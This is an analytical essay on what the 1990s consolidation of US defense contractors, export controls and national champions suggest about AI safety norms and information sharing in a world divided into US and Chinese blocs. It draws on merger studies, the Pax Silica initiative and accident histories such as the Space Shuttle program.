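# What defense industry consolidation suggests about AI safety in a world of rival blocs

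## What is being compared, and how divided is AI today?

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence, and both governments treat it as a source of national power. If a handful of AI and robotics companies, each tied to one of the two states, come to dominate their fields, how will they handle safety? Will they tell one another what went wrong when a system fails? Will they answer to the state, or will the state depend on them too heavily to hold them to account?

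Nobody can observe that future, but older industries have been through parts of it. Three histories seem close enough to study: the mergers of American defense contractors in the 1990s, export controls on military and dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military uses), and government support for favored companies. Writers often cite these histories as warnings, but some of the evidence is reassuring and deserves the same attention.

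Safety here covers both norms and information. A safety norm is a practice that people in an industry expect firms to follow to prevent accidents or loss of control, whether or not a law requires it. One example is testing, before release, whether a new model can break into computers. Safety information is knowledge of failures and near misses, their causes, the tests that reveal them and the fixes.

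### The three histories

During the Cold War the Pentagon bought its weapons from dozens of prime contractors, firms that deal directly with the government for a whole weapon or system and manage the suppliers below them. Budgets fell when the Cold War ended, and at a Pentagon dinner in 1993 officials warned the heads of these firms that most of the firms would not survive. Dubach (2026), in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, reports that 51 prime contractors were reduced to five. Consolidation is this shrinking of an industry to fewer, larger firms through mergers and exits. The Pentagon remained the one dominant buyer for most American weapons, a situation economists call monopsony. Such a buyer can dictate safety requirements, which ordinary customers cannot do. It also has a reason to keep the last maker of a weapon in business, regardless of that maker's safety record.

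Export controls are laws that require a license to provide foreigners with certain goods, software, knowledge or technical help. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its partners. Each side was a bloc, a group of states that share technology with each other and limit a rival group's access to it. Such limits can also make it hard to share safety information, because explaining how a machine fails often involves explaining how it works.

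A national champion is a company that a government favors with money, protection or contracts because it wants a leading firm of its own in that industry. European governments, for example, backed Airbus from 1970 against American aircraft makers. The same government usually also regulates the company's safety, and may do so leniently. This concern applies to robot makers as much as to aircraft makers. The term has returned in AI policy, where the United States now applies it to companies from other countries. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced a National Champions Initiative in February 2026 to bring partner countries' companies into the American "AI stack", the layers of chips, data centers, models and applications that AI runs on.

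### Who leads in AI, and by how much

Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train models but have a weaker claim to the lead.

In China, by contrast, Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, and their origins are unusual. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families. Xiaomi, which makes consumer products, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within twelve months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined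 them in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0 and reached OpenRouter's top three by the end of that month.

So the premise that a few companies dominate on each side fits the United States fairly well but, so far, hardly fits China. Marketplace traffic reflects price and fashion as well as ability, so it cannot show that dozens of Chinese companies are at the frontier. But Gul's further point, that China would still have other developers if one or two failed badly, holds without the traffic data. Punishing a company is therefore less risky for the Chinese government than for the US government, which has only three leading companies.

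The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the top of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Export controls and other restrictions may push Chinese models as much as nine months behind, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

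Test scores make the gap look much smaller than the lag in months does. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. Both kinds of figure can be right, because where scores bunch together near the top of a test, a few percent may represent most of a year's work. The lag in months is more useful for safety, since it roughly measures how long an American company could spend on extra testing before a Chinese one caught up.

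The number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones is only a rough measure of how divided AI is. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue for asking what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic computing, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A company that learns partly from its rival's models has less to learn when those models stop improving. If the American share is large, China would catch up more slowly during a pause than the lag suggests, and the two industries are less separate than the idea of a race implies.

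### Chips, computing and money

The United States has about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and China has 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Those figures are from May 2025, which is old for this industry. Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, a competitive Chinese model, entirely on Chinese chips rather than Nvidia's.

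Neither country controls the whole supply chain. The Dutch company ASML has the advanced lithography technology that prints circuits onto silicon, while China dominates supplies of rare earths and some other critical minerals, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng on US efforts to organize allies.

AI is funded mostly by private money, unlike older strategic technologies. Segal points out that public funding drove the discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In AI, Washington invested roughly $3.3 billion in nondefense research and development in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment passed $109 billion in 2024. Caixin Global reports a more recent AI Index figure of $285.9 billion. Segal concludes that the leading companies could set technical and safety standards that preempt any governments try to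 write. In China, by contrast, Segal says the Communist Party is in command and steers private effort toward its own goals, though companies' interests do not always match the state's.

### Pax Silica

The closest thing to an AI bloc is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven countries that signed the declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, including India and several European states. The European Commission signed on behalf of the European Union, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

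NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the short declaration in full. The signatories agree to deepen their economic partnership through shared incentives, infrastructure and investment security. They encourage joint work across the whole supply chain, including frontier models. They recognize a need to coordinate how they enforce their own policies for protecting sensitive technologies, and they "seek to build and deploy only trusted information networks", free from the control of "entities of concern". The declaration does not name China or use the word "safety", and the security it describes is security of supply and protection against rivals.

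The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the Pax Silica declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that contains no new semiconductor policy. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* favors the initiative but finds few tangible results after the June 2026 summit. It also reports the complaint that the initiative leaves out Canada and Mexico.

In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. According to the summary in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. This is the closest Pax Silica has come to a position on safety norms, and it leans against writing them into law.

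Then, on November 15, 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common framework for identifying the technologies and infrastructure that need protection, and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. The framework's "sensitive technologies" include knowledge as well as goods and software, which could cover knowledge of how a model fails. But ifeng notes that the signatories have no shared control list and no binding joint limits on exports to China. Pax Silica's members have therefore promised the sharing that the definition of a bloc calls for, but have left the restrictions it also calls for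 to each country's own laws.

Beijing objects to the project in any form. China's foreign ministry answered that AI belongs to all humanity and that states should not form closed circles around it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeats the objection and warns that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation.

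### Where the division is incomplete

Pax Silica's members still depend on China for some of what AI needs. ifeng reports that Washington wants the San Francisco Declaration to reduce reliance on the parts of the supply chain that China controls, especially rare earths and other critical minerals.

European doubts about the Pax Silica initiative are about dependence on America. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Euronews as reporting that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Netherlands announced its participation in June. Three months later, its government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier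 AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A state can evidently join the American supply chain without adopting the American view of regulation.

Open-weight models are a larger exception to the division between blocs. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the models, and Chinese companies are among the main suppliers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI (2026). That is half the lag CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, probably because the two estimates are based on different tests and models.

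This openness makes safety information easier to obtain, because outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Government testers already take an interest in such releases. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights within days. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American evaluation in which the model performed well below the latest frontier models at tasks such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Chinese testers have no comparable way to inspect the inner workings of a closed American model.

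### Who has made the comparison, and why

The comparison with defense contractors is current because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Dubach's essay, published on a personal blog, starts from those events.

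Dubach argues that AI companies become dependent on the government through access to classified networks and government-funded computing, and does not expect them to merge the way aircraft makers did. The Pentagon budgeted $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025 and requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in 2026. Its contracts run for years and tend to grow. The data company Palantir's contract for a military AI system, for example, grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. Classified work also requires separate offices and cleared staff, and a clearance takes 243 days on average. A company that has paid for these has an advantage over newcomers, and software already inside classified systems is expensive for the Pentagon to replace. Dubach sees early signs of this dependence in 2025, when Google removed an explicit prohibition on weapons from its AI principles.

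The essay acknowledges a serious objection to its own case. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that a 10% increase in government-funded defense research brings a 5–6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry, so military money need not reduce civilian work. Dubach replies that the volume of research may grow while its purposes narrow, which is plausible, but the essay supports this with only a few examples. The essay's own revenue figures are a bigger problem for its case, because they show that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic depended on the Pentagon in early 2026. Government contracts bring in about 5% of OpenAI's revenue and 2% of Anthropic's, compared with 92.5% of Lockheed Martin's.

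Others drew different lessons from the same dispute. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* argues that the stakes are becoming too high for governments to act only as customers and occasional regulators, though it doesn't compare AI companies with weapons makers. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, musing that advanced AI might have been better as a government project. Segal takes the episode as proof that the United States has not settled on a balance between AI companies and the state. All three writers are concerned with control, and none examines whether companies in this position would tell each other about accidents.

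### How to test the comparison

Any two concentrated industries with a government customer look alike in some ways, so resemblance alone is poor evidence that the comparison holds. A better test is to identify the mechanism that helped or harmed safety in the historical case, list the conditions it required, and check whether AI meets them at the end of 2026.

The simplest prediction is that AI companies will consolidate as the defense contractors did. The contractors consolidated because a dominant buyer cut its spending, told its suppliers that it could not sustain them all, and let them merge. This required suppliers with too few other customers, falling demand, and a government willing to approve the mergers. AI does not meet the first two conditions, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly to private customers and the Pentagon's AI budget is growing. The number of frontier developers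 may still shrink because training costs so much, but that would be a different mechanism, and it would not necessarily affect safety in the same way as defense consolidation did.

The answer can also differ by country. Governments usually spare a national champion from strict oversight because they have no substitute for it, and the United States, with three leading AI developers, is closer to that position than China, with dozens. Historical cases where a mechanism's conditions were present but the harm did not follow are as much evidence against the mechanism as accidents are for it.

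## How did American defense contractors become so few, and what did that change?

In 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, hosted a dinner for 20 to 25 leaders of defense companies. Perry used a graph to show them that the budget could not support so many companies. He predicted that some would go out of business and urged the others to combine and save on overhead. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) takes this account from Norm Augustine, a guest who was then chief executive of Martin Marietta and who nicknamed the dinner the Last Supper.

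The Pentagon offered to reimburse companies for part of the cost of restructuring, though it ordered no mergers. Restructuring meant cutting jobs, so the offer became known as "payoffs for layoffs". *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry and Implications for Defense Acquisitions* (Greenfield and Brady, 2008) describes how the Pentagon also took a more active part in antitrust policy, advising the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on defense mergers.

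The four largest defense mergers of the 1990s followed, according to Carril and Duggan's *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (2020). Northrop bought Grumman in 1994 after outbidding Martin Marietta, according to Brookings' *Merger Mania*. Lockheed and Martin Marietta combined in 1995. In 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, the Pentagon's largest contractor in 1990, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments.

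By 1998, five years after telling its suppliers that there were too many of them, the Pentagon was trying to keep the remaining few from combining. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman had announced a merger in July 1997, but the Justice Department challenged it with the Pentagon's support, and the companies gave up a year later. The reimbursements also ended in 1998. That spring, officials decided that they could not let a single supplier have the new DD-21 destroyer. Government Executive's *The End of Merger Mania* (1998) reports that they postponed the bid deadline by a month and pressed companies until there were two competing teams, Ingalls Shipbuilding with Raytheon and Bath Iron Works with Lockheed Martin.

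### What the count of 51 to five leaves out

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of prime contractors fell from 51 to five, a figure it took from a 2002 commission on the aerospace industry. The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. *Effective Competition and Market Concentration in the Defense Industrial Base* (Hyatt, 2023) cites a slightly different drop, from 50 to six between 1993 and 2000. The department's figures for particular weapons are more informative than either total.

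| American suppliers of | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The number of missile and aircraft contractors had stopped falling by 1998, but the number of shipbuilders and tracked-vehicle makers kept falling after the government stopped encouraging mergers.

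Contract spending became more concentrated, but by less than the drop in the number of companies would suggest. Carril and Duggan find that the five largest contractors received 21.7% of the Pentagon's contract dollars in 1990 and 31.3% in 2000. Even after that large increase, other contractors still received more than two-thirds of the money. The top five's share had fallen to 23.8% by 2010 and risen again to 30.2% by 2016.

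A diagram popular in defense briefings shows dozens of companies merging into a handful over 25 years. Greenfield and Brady call it the "eye chart" and object that it omits new entrants, the growing share of defense money that goes to services, and globalization. The Defense Department's 2022 figures have a similar gap. They list only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as suppliers of expendable rockets, a category that excludes SpaceX because it reuses its boosters.

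Hyatt goes further and doubts that the Pentagon has an unusual problem. The study uses the standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. On a scale from 0 to 1, a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal firms score 0.1. Between 2010 and 2019 the Pentagon's markets mostly averaged just under 0.15, the threshold for a moderately concentrated market under antitrust guidelines at the time, and the rest of the federal government's markets averaged about the same. The Pentagon awarded 37% to 56% of its money without competition, depending on the year, compared with 20% to 34% at other agencies. But when it did hold a competition, it was more likely than other agencies to get at least two bids.

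An average of this kind is a poor guide to weapons because it mixes fighter aircraft with engineering support, medicines and office services, which many companies sell. The consolidation that matters for a comparison with AI happened in markets where the Pentagon is the only American customer and there are only one to four suppliers.

### Did the Pentagon cause the mergers?

Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy defense secretary who is now at Vanderbilt University, argues that the dinner gets far too much credit for the consolidation. The defense budget had been falling since 1985. In 1992 Donald Yockey, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told a group of executives that mergers were inevitable and that the department would not choose the winners. Perry made much the same forecast a year later and also encouraged companies to merge.

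The supplier base began shrinking even earlier. Mullins cites a 1989 study in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987. Defense spending was near its peak in those years, so falling budgets cannot explain the loss.

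Mullins's explanation is that these companies were losing their civilian customers. In 1981 the Reagan administration ended a subsidy that had covered half the difference in cost between American and foreign shipyards, while foreign governments kept subsidizing theirs. By 1985, 93% of the work in American shipyards was military. The military share of aircraft production rose from 43% in 1977 to 66% in 1985 as airlines cut their orders. Lockheed and Martin Marietta both stayed independent through takeover attempts but emerged deeper in debt and more dependent on defense. Other companies left the defense business, including Chrysler, which sold its defense division to General Dynamics in 1982, and by the end of the decade IBM was choosing not to compete for Pentagon contracts. When the defense budget fell, the companies that remained had heavy debts and few other customers.

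Statistical work gives Mullins some support. In *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s*, Brady and Greenfield (2010) found structural breaks, dates when a data series starts to behave differently, in the defense data in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s. The wider economy and its merger activity also changed at roughly those times. They conclude that economy-wide forces drove the consolidation, largely independently of Pentagon policy. An earlier study by Nayantara Hensel, as Mullins reports it, found that defense mergers followed mergers in the rest of the economy more closely than they followed defense spending.

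There is also evidence for the older view. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 Boston Consulting Group study in which defense mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when military spending was falling, and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In Carril and Duggan's data, the share of the top five contractors hardly moved for nine years, through most of the budget decline, then began to climb steeply in 1994. The dinner could explain that timing, but so could the merger wave that was spreading through American industry at the time.

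Mullins is probably right that economic pressure started the consolidation. But the government decided how far it could go, because it had the power to stop mergers, as it showed in 1998. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up the mergers and helped some avoid antitrust challenges they deserved.

### What fewer contractors did to contracts and costs

Economists normally expect fewer sellers to mean higher prices. This is difficult to check because concentration can also result from a company's success. If one company finds a much better way to build radars, the Pentagon may stop asking for other bids, and the radar market will look concentrated and uncompetitive even though no companies merged.

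Carril and Duggan got around this by using the mergers. They took 4.3 million contract actions (new awards and changes to existing ones) from fiscal years 1985 to 2001 and sorted them into 97 markets, such as guided missiles, ships, and research and development. The same merger raised concentration much more in some markets than in others. If two companies hold shares a and b of a market, combining them raises the Herfindahl–Hirschman index by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab, so the increase is large only where both companies already had large shares.

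Carril and Duggan used market shares from before each merger to predict how much it would increase concentration, which let them isolate the part of concentration that the mergers caused. When Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged, for example, Martin Marietta had 20.68% of the market for guns and similar weapons and Lockheed only 0.02%, so the merger should have changed concentration there very little. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 21.62% and Martin Marietta 4.86%, which gives a predicted rise of about 0.02 in the concentration index. Over the following year, the index rose by about 0.04 in guided missiles and by only 0.006 in weapons. Carril and Duggan then compared outcomes in the markets that mergers affected heavily with outcomes in the others.

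The blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman provided a check on whether mergers caused these changes. If an unrelated trend had been at work wherever giant contractors overlapped, the markets where those two overlapped should have shown the same changes even without a merger, but they did not.

Concentration did change how the Pentagon bought things. Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger between two companies with 10% of a market each raised the share of money that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after receiving a single bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It also moved about 5% of the money from fixed-price contracts to cost-plus contracts, in which the government pays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. This meant that the government, rather than the contractor, bore the loss if that work ran over budget.

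Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in costs, although both changes should have made weapons more expensive and federal officials regard both kinds of contract as risky for that reason. Spending in the markets that became more concentrated fell relative to the rest. Contractors and officials revised their contracts less often after signing them, and terminated them no more often. Among 194 major weapons programs, the 118 whose contractors took part in the mergers cost 1% to 2% more than expected based on the other 76, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

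Carril and Duggan acknowledge that none of these tests is perfect. The contract data do not include quantities, so they cannot be used to calculate the price of a single missile. The mergers could also have raised costs at companies that did not merge, which would make the comparison between programs misleading. Still, the results of the three tests are consistent, and the Department of Defense likewise reports that studies have found no strong link between consolidation and the prices of its programs.

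### Why the Pentagon did not pay more

Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation is buyer power, a large customer's ability to hold down prices or dictate terms even when there are few sellers. The US government provides about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue. (The 92.5% that Dubach gives for government contracts probably includes foreign governments.) Many weapons have no other customer. The Pentagon also buys repeatedly, so a contractor that exploits one contract risks losing the next, and a large cost overrun can end a program. This is most true of the big programs, which Congress and the public watch closely.

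Carril and Duggan infer buyer power from the absence of a price increase rather than measuring it directly. They note that savings from the mergers could also have kept prices from rising by offsetting higher profit margins, and they say that more research is needed to separate the two explanations. Buyer power is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for why consolidation did less harm than expected.

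The more serious gap for safety is that the study's data would not reveal a decline in quality. A contractor that cannot raise its price may save money where the buyer is less likely to notice, for example by cutting back on field testing, as Carril and Duggan suggest. A missile that cost the same in 2000 as in 1990 but had gone through fewer tests would appear in the study as a case in which consolidation did no harm. Only accident and test records could show the difference.

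Later research on contract performance is less reassuring and less clear. Sanders and Huitink, in *What does consolidation mean for performance?*, found that the government was more likely to cancel contracts, in whole or in part, in more concentrated industries. Concentration did not affect how often contracts exceeded their cost ceilings, but the overruns were larger in concentrated industries. By contrast, Carril and Duggan had earlier found that terminations, if anything, became rarer.

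The two studies cover different years and ask somewhat different questions. The later one used Pentagon contracts from 2007 to 2016 and reports associations, and it had no set of mergers that could separate cause from effect. Its results also changed between versions. Hunter, Sanders and Huitink's *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies within Industrial Sectors* (August 2018) reported that greater concentration was associated with fewer contract terminations, whereas the summary that Hunter and colleagues published through CSIS reports an association with more terminations.

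It is unclear which result would be worse. A termination can mean that a contractor performed badly, but it can also mean that the government was still able to end the contract. The 2018 version suggested that officials may keep a poor contractor because they have no replacement. A low termination rate could therefore be a sign of good work or of dependence, and only evidence about individual contracts would show which.

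### How closely the Pentagon watches mergers

If government permission limits consolidation, it matters how many mergers the government examines. *Defense Industrial Base* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon assessed an average of 40 mergers and acquisitions a year from 2018 to 2022. About 400 took place annually in the defense industry, according to the most recent published estimate, from 2017.

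Most of the assessments begin when the antitrust agencies ask for the Pentagon's view of a large deal (at the time, one worth more than $111.4 million), so officials concentrate on competition. Under Pentagon policy they should also consider national security and innovation, but they have not done so routinely. The office responsible had two or three employees, and generally nobody checked later whether the risks it identified had come true. The Pentagon agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in April 2025, partly for lack of staff.

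These findings qualify the idea of a powerful buyer, because a buyer can use its leverage only if it has enough staff to notice a problem. The Pentagon had the leverage to block the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, one of the largest deals in the industry's history, but it is far less able to follow hundreds of small deals. It also cut its acquisition workforce by half between 1989 and 1999, just as the contractors were combining.

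### Are new defense companies repeating the pattern?

The small deals have become disputed because many involve companies that make drones, autonomous aircraft and military software. These companies are where the defense and AI industries come closest to overlapping. Hooper (2025), in *Another Last Supper and a New Era of Defense Giants*, argues that they present themselves as challengers while developing in the same way as the companies they challenge. Anduril, founded in 2017, bought Dive Technologies, Copious Imaging and Blue Force Technologies. Shield AI bought Martin UAV and Heron Systems. Hooper concedes that these purchases are much smaller than those of the 1990s, but thinks they have the same purpose of capturing a new part of the market.

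Hooper's main worry is lock-in. The armed forces increasingly want systems that work together on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and a company that can supply all of them may end up with no competitor able to replace it. The government would then have to buy from that company on whatever terms it offers. Hooper thinks programs meant to bring in newcomers do not help much. From 2016 to 2020, 40% of the Pentagon's small-business innovation awards went to 11% of the companies that received any.

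Walker (2025), in *Giants and the Myth of America's New Defense Consolidation*, replies that buying companies is different from consolidating an industry. New defense technology companies together received less than 1% of defense contract awards, while the five largest prime contractors received more than 33% in fiscal year 2023. The three companies Anduril bought had 151 employees in total. If Anduril bought companies with that many employees every quarter, it would need almost 200 years to match Lockheed Martin's workforce.

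Walker also argues that acquisitions can add a competitor. After buying Blue Force, Anduril beat Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Boeing to a place in the Air Force's program for uncrewed combat aircraft. The mergers of the 1990s were a response to shrinking demand, while today's are happening as defense budgets and private investment grow. Walker puts the venture capital invested at more than $130 billion over four years. As for lock-in, Walker points out that the Pentagon has been asking for open designs that let different companies plug in their own hardware and software.

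Both writers have an interest in the outcome. Hooper works for a firm that advises small defense businesses, and Walker is Anduril's senior director for policy. Walker's case is stronger on the facts as of mid-2025. Under Carril and Duggan's formula, concentration barely changes when a company buys another that has almost no share of the market, because the product of their shares is close to zero. Lockheed and Martin Marietta were both established sellers of missiles, whereas Blue Force had 81 employees.

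The formula uses only present market shares, but Hooper is worried about future ones. A small company with no sales might have become a serious rival if it had not been bought. Walker's 1% figure also covers the whole defense budget, including fuel, construction and ships, so it is little help in judging who leads in autonomous aircraft. Walker describes that market and others like it as among the most competitive in defense, but gives no market shares to support this. The Pentagon also seldom reviews purchases of this size. If the pattern of the 1990s returns in military robotics, it could do so through a long series of deals that are each too small to attract attention.

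### Would AI companies merge for the same reasons?

Falling demand stands out in the standard story, and AI companies do not face it now. If defense companies merge more when budgets shrink and less when they grow, as the Boston Consulting Group's figures suggest, AI companies have little reason to merge now.

Mullins's history makes that less comforting. Tens of thousands of suppliers left the defense industry in the 1980s, while military spending was high. The growth in spending hid how many of those that remained had lost their other customers, and they entered the 1990s in debt and dependent on a single source of money. AI developers depend on investors in a similar way. As long as investors expect large returns, a developer can spend more than it earns. If investors lost confidence, the developers with the largest commitments and the smallest incomes would face roughly the choice that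 Perry described to the contractors, even if no official presented it to them.

AI might therefore be more like the defense industry of 1985 than that of 1993. Investment could instead keep growing, or revenue could catch up with it before the growth stops. But the possibility of a downturn makes strong demand today weak evidence of how many AI companies there will be in ten years.

Different kinds of companies would probably survive consolidation in AI than survived it in defense. Diversified companies tended to leave defense, as Chrysler and IBM did, because they had better uses for their money, while the specialists stayed and merged. In AI, the diversified companies have strong reasons to stay. Google can fund new models from its advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have much less other income to rely on. A fall in investment would put more pressure on the specialists, and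 a large technology company would be a natural buyer for one of them.

### What could still concentrate AI

The cost of computing could reduce the number of developers even if investment holds up. Hunter and colleagues explain in their 2018 study that where the cost of each unit falls as production rises, a few large firms can supply a market more cheaply than many small ones. Training a frontier model fits this description well. The developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer. Each user also adds running costs, which weaken this advantage but do not remove it. If each generation of models costs several times as much to train as the last, some companies will eventually be unable to pay for the next one.

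New weapons programs became rare, and the Department of Defense notes that a company that lost one competition often could not afford to keep its designers until the next. When it left the market, the next competition had one fewer bidder. An AI developer that skips a generation could find it similarly hard to return, because its researchers would have gone to competitors.

So far, though, companies such as Xiaomi and Meituan have kept entering AI slightly behind the frontier. A newcomer can learn from published models and its rivals' outputs, while a shipbuilder has no comparable way to learn to build a destroyer. Rising costs may therefore leave very few companies at the frontier and many close behind it. Consolidation would then be less complete than in defense, where the Pentagon had no substitute to buy when it lost a supplier of tracked vehicles.

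American antitrust law is another obstacle. A merger between two of the three leading American developers would resemble the deal the government stopped in 1998 more than the four it allowed. If two companies with 30% of a market each merged, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would rise by 0.18, nine times as much as in Carril and Duggan's example of two companies with 10% each. Washington also has a practical reason to want several suppliers. When it broke with Anthropic, it could turn to OpenAI at once. If the two had been one company, the Pentagon would have had to look further for a replacement or accept the company's limits.

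But rivalry with China could lead officials to approve a merger they would otherwise oppose, if they believed the United States needed one company large enough to stay ahead. Perry's Pentagon similarly supported mergers that it thought would preserve essential capabilities. Companies can also concentrate talent without a conventional merger, and counting mergers would miss much of that. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and licensed its models without buying the company.

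### Who would have buyer power over an AI company?

Carril and Duggan's most reassuring finding is that costs did not rise even though competition fell. They attribute this to buyer power, which requires a customer that provides much of the seller's income and expects to buy again. The Pentagon was such a customer for Lockheed Martin. The finding may not hold for AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn only a small part of their revenue from government contracts, as Dubach's figures showed.

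The difference was visible in the dispute over military use. Anthropic refused the government's terms and lost its federal business, which it could afford to lose. A company that earned 70% of its revenue from the US government could hardly have done the same. Anthropic's refusal is what one would expect when the government has little buyer power over a seller, but one case does not prove a general rule, and Anthropic may have had reasons unrelated to money.

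The government does have this leverage over some parts of the industry. The Pentagon is the main customer for combat drones and the only one for AI systems built to run on its classified networks. A company that specializes in either is in much the same position as an older defense contractor, so the Pentagon could write safety tests into its contracts and expect the company to carry them out. Robotics companies that sell mainly to factories or households are closer to OpenAI's position, because losing a military contract would leave most of their business intact.

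Customers' freedom to go elsewhere currently restrains prices and bad behavior among the leading AI developers. A business that dislikes one company's model can move its work to another's, or to an open-weight model that it runs itself. A wave of mergers would weaken this competition. When competition among weapons makers declined, the Pentagon still controlled most of the money and had a reason to bargain hard. A merged AI company would face millions of customers, none of them large enough to do the same. Consolidation could therefore hurt AI customers more than it hurt the Pentagon. A government that wanted safety commitments from such a company would have to get them through legislation, because its contracts would be too small a part of the company's business.

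## What happened to safety when a few contractors served one customer?

We can judge from accident investigations, but not from contract prices, whether consolidation made products less safe. Three American programs have left detailed records: the Space Shuttle, which a joint venture of two large contractors came to operate; the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that one industrial team builds for three military services; and the nuclear submarine fleet, which only two shipyards build. The Shuttle and the Osprey have poor safety records and the submarines have an excellent one, although all three relied on very few companies. Asking who could have stopped an unsafe decision in each program helps explain the difference.

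### The Space Shuttle gets one main contractor

In 1994 NASA, the US space agency, was running the Shuttle through 86 contracts with 56 companies. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the agency combined many of these contracts into one. In March 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, recommended that a single business run Shuttle operations with much less NASA oversight. The committee considered the Shuttle mature and reliable. It also thought that using so many contractors had blurred responsibility, and it expected consolidation to help.

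Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, the two main operations contractors, answered NASA's request for bids by forming an equally owned joint venture, United Space Alliance. NASA chose it in November 1995 without a competition and signed the contract on October 1, 1996. Boeing took over Rockwell's half that December, when it bought Rockwell's aerospace business.

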